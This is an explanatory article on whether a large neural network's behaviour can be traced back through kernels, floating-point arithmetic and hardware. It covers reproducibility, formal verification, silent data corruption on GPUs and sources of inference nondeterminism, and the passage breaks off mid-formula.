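# Whether large neural networks can be traced from hardware to emergent behaviour

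## What a complete trace would contain

A large neural network is a computer program that mostly multiplies and adds very long lists of numbers. Programmers write the procedure for multiplying and adding, but an automatic process of adjustment called training sets most of the numbers. Those numbers determine whether the program translates Finnish, writes working code or produces gibberish. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks.

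A complete trace would be an unbroken, checkable account of emergent behaviour in large models, with links connecting each layer of description to the next, down to the machine instructions and the hardware running them. Some of what large models do, alone or together, is emergent, meaning that nobody specified it and it is not evident from the parts. Reading the source code, the usual way to find out why a program did something, explains little about a neural network's behaviour because the code is much the same whatever the model has learned.

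### From voltages to behaviour

The bottom layer consists of voltages. A circuit on a chip holds a high or a low voltage, which engineers read as 1 or 0, and these bits form the second layer. Groups of bits (often 16 or 32 in this field) represent numbers. Instructions are the chip's elementary commands on those numbers, such as fetching one, multiplying two, or adding the product to a third. A kernel is a compiled program that combines many instructions to carry out one larger operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Accelerators are chips, most often graphics processors (GPUs), that can do thousands of multiplications at once.

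Kernels turn arrays of numbers into other arrays of numbers. In a language model, the first array represents the text, which software has already split into tokens (words or pieces of words). After many kernels have run, the last array holds a score for every token that could come next. Most of the arrays in between exist for a fraction of a second. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 8 billion weights.

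The layer above the weights consists of features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers identify with a concept or a function, such as one that appears whenever the text mentions a bridge. Nothing on the chip labels these patterns, so researchers have to find them by analysis, and two teams may divide up the same activity differently. The top layer is behaviour, which includes the text a model produces, the tools it operates and what a group of models does together. The links up to the arrays and weights have right answers that an engineer can check bit by bit, but links from weights to features and from features to behaviour are claims that need experimental support.

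A complete trace would also have to follow two computations, the first of which is training. Training starts from random weights. At each step, software takes a batch of text, which may hold several million tokens, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. Changing all the weights accordingly is one gradient step, and a training run consists of a very long series of them. The optimizer, the procedure that sets the size of each change, usually keeps its own running averages from step to step.

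The second computation is each later run of the finished model on a prompt, with the weights fixed. Explaining why a model gave a certain answer involves both computations. The run produces the answer from the prompt and the weights. Training, which may have ended a year earlier in another building, gave the weights their values.

### Recorded, repeatable, explained

There are three grades of success in tracing a link, and an ordinary program can show how they differ. Suppose an insurer prices car policies with a program that simulates 10,000 possible years of accidents and averages the cost. On Monday it quotes a customer £412.17. On Tuesday a clerk enters the same details and gets £411.90. The prices differ because the program generates its random accidents from a seed, a starting number it takes from the clock. Nobody saved Monday's clock reading, so the insurer has a record of Monday's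 result but can't repeat it.

The insurer then changes the program to save the seed, so any later quote can be reproduced to the penny. But the customer wants to know why her neighbour pays £60 less, and rerunning the program won't explain that. The explanation might be that the program counts her postcode twice, once under theft and once under flooding. A programmer can test this by deleting one of the two lines and checking whether the price falls by the predicted amount.

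The same grades apply to a neural network. A link is *recorded* if someone saved its inputs and outputs at the time. It is *repeatable* if someone can run the step again from saved material and get the same bits. It is *explained* if someone can state which parts of the lower layer produced the result and correctly predict what happens when those parts change.

The grades do not have to be reached in order. A programmer could have found the double postcode even if the quotes had varied by 30 pence between runs. With exact repetition, a researcher can be sure that the computation under study is the one that took place, and can also change a single number and know that every later difference comes from that change. This leaves open whether a perfect record would by itself explain anything about a large model.

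### Why the order of a sum matters

The difficulty of repeating a computer's calculation exactly starts with rounding. Chips store most of a neural network's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, illustrates rounding with a decimal format of three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which this format rounds to 1250.

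The 64-bit format that many programming languages use by default keeps far more digits, but it runs out as well. Write 1e20 for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Near 1e20, neighbouring numbers in this format are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 leaves 1e20 unchanged and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab also took eight numbers whose true total is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and added them up after each shuffle. This produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

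Tiny numerical differences can prevent a language model's computation from repeating bit for bit. Its matrix multiplications contain sums with thousands of terms, and an accelerator divides such a sum among many small processors before combining the partial results. How the sum is divided can change the last bit of the result, and this depends on the kernel and the model of chip. With common kernels, it also depends on how many other requests the server is processing, but batch-invariant kernels avoid this dependence. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can decide which one the model outputs, and that choice may affect everything it writes afterwards.

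Rounding alone does not make the arithmetic random. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a single GPU gave the same bits every time. Rounding means that adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, but something else has to change the order. One cause is the atomic add, an instruction that lets a hundred processor cores each add a number to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

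### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software and settings. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *OPEN-1B*, their report on a model whose training outsiders can replay step by step, because the "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning software guarantees only determinism.

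Two kinds of chip disagree partly because they add numbers in different orders and partly because of the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Without it, a chip rounds the product and then rounds again after the addition. In the three-digit decimal format, 1.23 × 1.23 - 1.51 gives 0.0029 with a single rounding, because the exact product is 1.5129. Rounding the product first gives 1.51, so the answer is 0. Compilers choose between the two methods for speed, and their choice varies by chip.

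Hardware also differs in how it handles subnormals, the numbers so close to zero that the format can hold them only with reduced precision. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs treat them as exactly zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. They solve this by making every machine treat subnormals as zero. Bitwise reproducibility generally requires every machine to adopt the conventions of the least capable one.

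A company that keeps its old machines and software can check much of a trace just by rerunning the computation deterministically. An outsider with different chips can't, because a mismatch might come from tampering or only from the chips adding numbers differently.

### The size of a literal log

The obvious way to build a trace is to record everything as it happens. Nobody has built such a log, so the sizes and ratios that follow are calculated from published estimates.

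For each token, a typical language model uses nearly every weight once, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore does about 8 billion multiply-adds per token. Saving each result as a 4-byte number would take 32 gigabytes per token, or 32 terabytes for a 1,000-token answer.

A trace of training would be far larger. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and in July 2026 it still listed this as the largest known run. Larger ones may exist, since companies often don't disclose the figure (background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so Grok 4's training took 2.5 × 10²⁶ multiply-adds. At 4 bytes each, the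 log would be about 10²⁷ bytes, or a million zettabytes.

Estimates of the world's storage differ mainly in what they include:

- IDC, a market-research firm, counted 6.7 zettabytes of installed capacity of all kinds in 2020 and forecast growth of 19.2% a year, which would give about 16 zettabytes in 2025. The 7.9 zettabytes for 2021 in IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* fit that path fairly well.
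- Monroe (2025), in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before*, counts only the storage of businesses and cloud companies. He puts the rarely used 70% of it at 4.7 zettabytes in 2024, which implies 6.7 in all.
- The Gartner analysts Kim, Unsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Analysis*, restrict themselves to data centres and arrive at just over 1 zettabyte for 2024.

Even by the most generous estimate, the log of this one training run would fill the world's storage about 60,000 times. Future growth in storage won't close the gap. Monroe expects business storage to pass 200 zettabytes in 2050, which is one five-thousandth the size of the log. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

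The disks needed to store the log would alone cost $20 quadrillion at the 2025 price of $20 per terabyte used in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is about 40 million times the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. By the paper's figure for disk power, the disks would use as much electricity in two and a half seconds as the whole training run did. Each chip would also have to output more than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) every second, based on Epoch AI's estimate that training took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 accelerators.

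An engineer could reasonably save only the finished arrays that pass from one kernel to the next, instead of every intermediate sum. If each finished number is the sum of 10,000 products, a fairly generous assumption, the log shrinks by a factor of 10,000. One token then takes about 3 megabytes, so saving the arrays for a single answer is practical. The training run would still take 100 zettabytes, six times the highest estimate of the world's storage in 2025. The smaller log also omits the instructions inside each kernel, so it doesn't cover the lowest level of the trace.

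### What has to be saved for replay

The remaining option is replay, which means saving what determined a computation and recomputing any part of it on demand. This takes far less space than a literal log. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, and a common kind holds three numbers for each weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bytes per number, that is 96 gigabytes, no more than a literal log of three tokens would take.

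Storing a result is sometimes cheaper than recomputing it. Zheng and colleagues compared the two for AI-generated pictures, which take about 3 megabytes each to store and a full run of the image generator to recreate. When they applied their cost model to 2.07 billion requests from a commercial image service, regenerating pictures from their prompts cost over 100 times as much as storing them. The cheapest option was to save a compact array from late in the generation process and recompute only the last stage, at about half the cost of storing the finished pictures. A neural network's trace is the opposite case, because the full record is enormous compared with the work of producing it. Checkpoints still allow a similar compromise. Donaghy and colleagues kept one every 100 steps, so reaching any step of their run means recomputing at most 99 others first.

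Replay works only if the saved material is complete. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists seven things that together determine a trained model's behaviour: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, the hardware, and the resulting weights. Hatta is writing about open-source licensing and takes as his model the "reproducible builds" movement, in which software projects such as Debian try to ensure that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, bit for bit. Replay requires the code, inputs, starting state, random seeds and order of operations.

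The code in a complete trace includes the compiler, the numerical libraries and the chip's driver as well as the text that programmers wrote. All of these affect which instructions run, so the record needs their exact versions and the settings. The inputs to a single run are the prompt, any hidden instructions from the operator and whatever the model fetched from outside, such as a web page that may since have changed. The inputs to training are the exact texts in their exact order. Hatta argues that similar data will not give the same weights, and criticises the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI for accepting a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a similar system.

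The starting state of a run is the set of weights. For a stretch of training, it is a checkpoint and the position reached in the data. A random seed is useless without its generator. Donaghy and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs, Apple's GPUs and ordinary processors each come with their own generator, so the same seed produces different random numbers on each. They instead use a generator in which the value at position *i* depends only on the seed and *i*, so the numbers are the same whichever processor draws them and however many share the work.

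Ordinary record-keeping is most likely to miss the order of operations, because nobody writes it down as data. A complete trace requires that order to be fixed inside each kernel, in the sequence of batches, and in the sums that combine results across chips.

Even with all five, a replay can differ from a log written during the original run. The log would contain whatever the chip did, including its errors, while a replay on a sound machine produces what the code specifies. If the original chip made a mistake, nobody would notice the difference without something from the original run to compare. A hash, which is a short string computed from all the bits of the model's state, is enough, because in practice it differs if any bit differs. If a hash is saved after every step, the first mismatch shows where the original and the replay diverged. This method can't check voltages, because the second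 machine has its own voltages and only the bits can match. For the lowest links, a trace has to rest on other evidence that the chip and the compiled code did what their designers specified.

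## Checking that the chip and the compiled code did what was specified

Two machines may produce identical bits and still both deviate from what their designers intended. To check the chip and the compiled code, an engineer needs a specification, which states precisely what each layer should do, and evidence that the layer met it.

### One multiplication from voltage to kernel

Suppose a chip multiplies 1.5 by 2.5. In binary these numbers are 1.1 and 10.1. One small circuit computes the position of the binary point, and another multiplies the digits as whole numbers, 11 (three) by 101 (five).

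Each digit is a voltage on a wire. The specification at this level gives the range of voltages that counts as 0, the range that counts as 1, and how soon after each clock tick a wire must settle into one of them. Transistors make up gates, whose specifications are truth tables. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The multiplier uses gates to make one copy of 101 for each 1 in 11, shifts the second copy one place left, and adds the two. The sum 101 + 1010 is 1111, and putting the point back gives 11.11, or 3.75 in decimal. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the result of a multiplication as the exact product, rounded to a number the format can hold.

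The specification for instructions is the chipmaker's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the numbers stored on the chip. Kernels are harder to specify. The mathematical definition of a matrix product doesn't set the order in which the terms of each sum are added. A specification that determines every bit of the result must also give that order, the precision of the partial sums and when rounding happens.

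Testing can cover only a tiny share of the cases. Two 32-bit inputs can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years.

### Small computers with a proof

A machine-checked proof covers every case. Engineers write the design and its specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step of the argument that the design meets the specification. Lööw and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* to link software to hardware. They started from CakeML, a compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program prescribes. They then designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit description implements Silver's instruction set. Both proofs used the same definition of the instruction set, so they combined into a single theorem about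 a source program running on the circuit. The team ran the result on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The method could handle programs as complex as a compiler.

Erbsen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, built a device that receives network packets and switches a lightbulb on or off. They proved that the device's inputs and outputs always follow a short specification. The proof covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set.

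Both theorems stop at a description of the circuit. Unverified tools turned that description into settings for the FPGA, and the proofs assume that every wire in the physical circuit settles at the right voltage in time. The proofs therefore cover the steps from source code to circuit design for a single processor core, whereas a modern accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units working at once.

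### Working out a closed chip's arithmetic

Accelerators have no comparable proof, partly because manufacturers don't publish enough of the specification. Nvidia's GPUs execute a binary code called SASS, which has little documentation and changes with each generation of chips. cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, comes without source code and chooses a kernel for each job by unpublished rules, so the arithmetic can change with the size of the batch. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the vendor's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may regroup a sum. A driver update can therefore change the bits of the result even if the kernel hasn't changed.

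The tools also change too fast for formal methods to keep up. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) explain in *RESOLVE* that existing verifiers don't fully model the tensor-core instructions, asynchronous memory transfers and synchronization patterns in current kernels. AI systems now write kernels faster than people can review them.

Researchers have recovered some of the missing specification by testing the chips. Tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small matrices in one instruction, have undocumented rounding rules. Researchers can infer these rules by feeding in carefully chosen numbers and examining the output bits. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and *MMA-Sim* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) present software models, built from such tests, that aim to match the hardware bit for bit. With enough of these software models, a researcher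 can emulate a neural network's whole run without the chip, though slowly.

Nvidia's A100 accelerator can return an inexact sum even when its output format can hold the exact one. With 16-bit inputs, its tensor cores compute each product exactly, then align a group of products and the running total with the largest of them. They keep 24 binary places below the largest term's leading digit and drop the rest without rounding. Suppose the running total is 1 and eight products are each 2⁻²⁶. The exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²³, which the 32-bit output format can hold. But the tensor core returns 1, because each product is too small to reach the 24th place and is dropped before the addition.

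Yang and colleagues assume a simpler rule, in which the tensor core adds the products within an instruction exactly and rounds once. All their measurements agreed with it. However, they mostly wanted to know whether two kernels give the same bits, and two kernels that issue the same instructions on the same chip can match even if the assumed rule is wrong.

Yang and colleagues mainly study the order of additions across instructions, which depends on how a kernel divides up each long sum. They wrote a compact description of the choices that fix this order, leaving out settings that affect only speed. They then used profiling and numerical experiments to work out which choices cuBLAS makes. In their tests on three recent Nvidia systems, kernels they wrote from this description matched cuBLAS bit for bit, except in cases affected by a bug they discovered in cuBLAS.

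They also changed Triton, a widely used language and compiler for GPU kernels, so that it can enforce a fixed order of addition. The order is a balanced tree, in which neighbouring numbers are added in pairs, then the pair totals in pairs, and so on. Eight numbers take three rounds instead of seven successive additions, because the additions within each round can run in parallel. Of 27 kernels, 19 ran within 10% of their speed with the order left free, and a few ran faster.

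To verify the compiler's output, the team built a program that checks whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits. It is sound, meaning it never reports that two kernels are equivalent when they aren't, but it sometimes fails to identify equivalent kernels. For Nvidia chips it reads PTX, the last textual form of the code before the assembler turns it into SASS, so the assembler's translation remains unproved.

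### Testing and proving kernels

RESOLVE checks a fast new kernel against a slower, trusted one by working directly on the SASS. Engineers usually run both kernels on a few inputs and accept small differences in the outputs, because the faster kernel may legitimately add numbers in a different order. A tolerance wide enough to allow this can also hide a bug. Tests can also miss a race, in which two threads (parallel strands of a program) use the same memory without a set order. The result then depends on timing, and the timing that causes an error may never occur during a test.

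Vedadi Gargary and colleagues check for races by delaying selected memory operations and seeing whether any bit of the result changes. An AI agent then rewrites the two kernels being compared in a simpler form, with as little parallel work as possible. The procedure accepts a rewrite only if it gives the same bits as the original in every test. Agents then translate the simple versions into a formal language and prove that both compute the same mathematical function. A proof checker verifies the result, so nobody has to trust the agents.

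The team applied this to kernels GPT-5.6 Sol had written for a set of 100 standard tasks. All had passed the usual tests, but RESOLVE found that two were wrong. In three "mega-kernels", which pack an entire model into one kernel, it found four previously unreported issues, at least two of them clear bugs. All four involved memory shared across distant parts of the chip.

The proof is about real-number arithmetic, which has no rounding, so it doesn't determine the output bits. It also relies on tests to connect the simple versions to the code that runs. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem for Silver, but it covers production kernels that existing verifiers can't handle directly.

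### Recording instructions as they run

RESOLVE inserts its delays with NVBit, Nvidia's tool for adding code to a compiled GPU program while it runs. NVBit can place a call before or after a chosen SASS instruction. The call can count executions, record a memory address and the thread that used it, or read and change the numbers in the chip's registers (its smallest and fastest storage). NVBit needs no source code, so it also works on closed-source libraries.

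As with a literal log, the main obstacle is the volume of data. The 100 tasks in the RESOLVE test each produced up to about 10¹¹ memory references. At 8 bytes per address, storing the addresses alone for one of the largest tasks would take 800 gigabytes. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore count the references first and then, where necessary, trace only a random sample of thread groups. In their pilot runs, delaying operations at random took hours per kernel. When they aimed the delays at possible conflicts, the median test took 88 seconds.

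The slowdown from instrumentation depends on how much code one adds and how often it runs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, measured it for training runs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Computing a checksum of the outputs after every kernel added 683.9% to the running time. Checking after every layer of the model added 36.6%, and checking only where chips exchange data added 4.3%. Even the slowest version records far less than an instruction-by-instruction trace.

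Instrumentation can also change the behaviour it is meant to record. When the ByteDance team added heavy instrumentation to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra code altered the timing. A faulty chip may therefore not repeat an error when someone reruns the computation with detailed recording.

### How a chip gives a wrong number without an error

The proofs assume that every wire settles at the right voltage in time, and silent data corruption can occur when that assumption fails. According to a vendor analysis cited by Zheng and colleagues, repeated intensive computation puts electrical stress on circuits and gradually changes their resistance. A circuit that only just meets its timing may then switch too late, so the next circuit picks up a 0 instead of a 1. The result is still a valid number, so nothing raises an error.

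Memory usually has error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that reveal when a stored number has changed. They can't detect a number that was already wrong when it reached memory. If a faulty multiplier returns 13 for 3 × 5, the extra bits will match 13 and reveal no error.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Temperature, clock speed and hardware error counts looked the same as on healthy chips. Pre-deployment testing had caught a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Some chips failed only on particular operations or ranges of numbers. When the team replayed the computation that had triggered an alarm, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

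Engineers can sometimes trace a wrong number to a particular part of the chip. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, another ByteDance study. They found errors in a regular pattern across a large output matrix, often four in a row. They added an instruction that reported which part of the GPU had computed each wrong number, and it was always unit 94. The same inputs produced correct results on that unit's ordinary arithmetic circuits, so the fault had to lie in its matrix circuits. On another machine, one bit of a stored number changed between two stages of training, and the memory's error-correcting codes did not detect it.

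Such faults occur regularly in large fleets. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a report from Google of a disruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and six cases at Meta in a 54-day run. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one incident per 2 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. At that rate, there would have been about 125 incidents in the 246 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

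The rate will vary with the age and type of the chips, and it fell at ByteDance as engineers removed faulty ones. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so a company that counts only crashes and obviously bad results will miss most incidents.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 1.0 gives about 1.008. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two. The factor is 256 for the fourth exponent bit from the bottom and 2¹²⁸ for the top one, so flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

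Altenbernd and colleagues used NVBit to flip bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions while training small language models. They restored the original bits after each instruction, so that only the calculation was wrong. On a 60-million-parameter model, flips in the fraction and the sign had no noticeable effect on the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Exponent flips that changed a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536 increased the loss. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), a value that spreads through later calculations and can halt training.

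Faults also did much more harm in the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, than in the forward pass, which makes the predictions. Faults in the forward pass mostly had short-lived effects. Most training software limits the damage by scaling down any set of changes that exceeds a fixed maximum size. But if a fault makes the size infinite, this safeguard divides by infinity and sets every change to zero. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its running averages from earlier steps. In a run spread over thousands of chips, one corrupted number could in principle waste a whole step's work on all of them, though the team tested only a single GPU.

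These experiments were stress tests, with many flips in each affected step and far more faults than real hardware produces. In the longest ones, faults occurred on average once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss of the 60-million-parameter model was 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. The damage was similar in models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. When the software checked for abnormal weight changes and repeated any suspicious step, the loss returned to normal and training slowed by about 1%. The team switched the faults off during the repeated step, but a real defective chip might produce them again.

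Hardware faults can change a model's weights even when its loss looks normal. In the 1,000-step experiments comparing different kernels and bits, every run with faults ended with different weights from its fault-free counterpart, including runs whose loss was normal. A rare hardware fault can therefore be one of the causes that a complete trace must include, even if nobody would notice it from the model's overall performance.

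*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service, because artificial bit flips may not resemble real defects. The researchers ran the same deterministic training on faulty and healthy machines and compared the output of each part of the model, the result of a single weight update, and the result of a longer stretch of training. When they wanted to study errors one at a time, they kept the machines synchronized so that errors would not accumulate.

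The effects varied widely between machines. Most errors in individual outputs and updates were small, yet some training runs ended with substantially different weights, and some had sudden spikes in loss. Ma and colleagues thus saw real faults cause the same kinds of damage as the artificial ones had. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports further experiments on real defective hardware, which found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training was to begin with. The number of corrupted bits alone therefore can't predict how much a model will change.

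*TrainSDC* (2026), which also used artificial faults, draws a similar distinction based on how often faults occur. Frequent faults stopped unprotected training from converging on a useful model. With the study's protections, training still converged and ended close to the fault-free result.

### Finding the faulty chip

Running every calculation twice would catch many errors but double the cost. Matrix multiplication allows a cheaper check. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

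C**1** = (AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones. Computing the right-hand side takes far less work than multiplying the full matrices again. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a chip that works correctly, and with 16-bit numbers this can hide a real error. Lei and colleagues therefore compute the sums from the tensor core's 32-bit results, before rounding them to 16 bits. If the two sides differ by a suspicious amount, the system later recomputes part of the product and compares the bits.

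The system also uses calculations that training software already does twice to save memory. In production it slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of the matrix multiplications. It caught all eight machines known to be faulty, while the chip vendor's diagnostic tests caught two. The comparison put the vendor's tests at a disadvantage, because these machines had passed offline testing before they entered service.

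Zheng and colleagues also found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs. Their system repeats the exact work that triggered an alarm, compares results between groups of machines, and narrows the search to a single GPU. It has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. The method requires deterministic software, because without it even healthy machines would produce different results.

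Another approach is to compare chips by majority vote. Large training runs usually have several groups of chips that hold the same part of the model. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) gives one chip from each group the same inputs and random numbers, has them repeat a small part of the training step, and compares short hashes of the results. If most of the hashes agree, a chip whose hash differs is suspect. The method needs at least three chips, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong.

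SCOUT located the faulty chip in all 344 tests with artificially altered numbers and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. Wang created these faults in software and tested on at most 16 A100s, so it isn't clear how well the system would find the rare, input-dependent defects seen at ByteDance. SCOUT also uses its checks to mark which checkpoints are safe. An ordinary file check can confirm that a checkpoint hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that the weights were correct when saved.

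Voting has a more basic limit. If every chip runs the same faulty code, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

### From bad answers down to a compiler bug

In early August 2025, some users of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed public account of how engineers traced such a symptom downwards. They eventually found three separate faults, none of them in the models' weights:

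| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A server setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

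The wrong server setting produced obvious symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The compiler bug was harder to find. Its history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable next token on TPUs, Google's accelerators. This happened even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to choose the most probable token every time. The engineers added a workaround.

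The cause was a mismatch in number precision. Claude computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler was allowed to run some operations in 32 bits because the chip does these faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In bfloat16 both round to about 0.4004, while 32 bits keep them apart. An operation in bfloat16 and one in 32 bits can then pick different tokens as the most probable, and the software that narrows down the candidates may drop the correct one. XLA's default settings permitted the change in precision, and the failure came from combining it with code written for the same precision throughout.

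In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Approximate top-k is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

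The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually reduced it to a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They sent the code to the XLA team and switched to an exact version of the operation, which was slightly slower.

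Diagnosis took weeks for several other reasons. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

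An exact replay would have helped the engineers reproduce a bad answer, but with the same compiler it would have produced the same wrong token. To show that the token was wrong, they needed a specification or an independent implementation, and here the ordinary processors provided the latter. They never reproduced the compiler bug for Sonnet 4, and reversed the change as a precaution.

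## Repeating one run of a model bit for bit

Sending a model the same prompt at temperature zero doesn't always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the server is processing, all 1,000 answers were identical.

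### Atomic adds and changing batches

The forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds, which are often blamed for such differences because they add numbers in the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish. Kernel writers avoid them with little loss of speed, either by giving a whole sum to one core or by combining partial sums in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would therefore produce the same bits both times.

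In practice the set of requests keeps changing. A server combines requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the size of the batch affects which kernels run and how they divide up long sums. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Both calculations are deterministic, but a user still gets varying answers because other people's requests change the batch size.

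Some kernels for quantized weights, which are stored as small integers to save memory, still use atomic adds. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found them while testing ordinary inference software for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. A quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave the same bits every time with one kernel but not with another, whose source code contains atomic adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking also failed to repeat, and Cankaya traced this to the step that converts its 4-bit integer (INT4) weights back to floating-point numbers. The other mixture-of-experts models tested, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, all repeated exactly.

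If a run varies because of atomic adds, engineers have to replace the kernel, since the order of the adds depends on memory delays, clock speed and even the chip's temperature, which no practical log records. If the result depends only on the batch, they can either use batch-invariant kernels or record the batch sizes.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A rounding difference changes the text only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often near-ties occur in three small models. They calculated the gap between the top two candidates as the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities, which is measured in nats. A gap of 0.1 nats means one token is about 10% more probable than the other. The median gap was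 between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, which is far too large for rounding to matter. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, and running the same 16-bit model on a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats.

Among near-ties, the share of positions with a gap below *x* is roughly ρ*x*, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size Δ changes the token only if it exceeds the gap and favours the second candidate, which it does half the time. For an answer of *L* tokens, this gives:

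chance per token: p ≈ ½ρΔ

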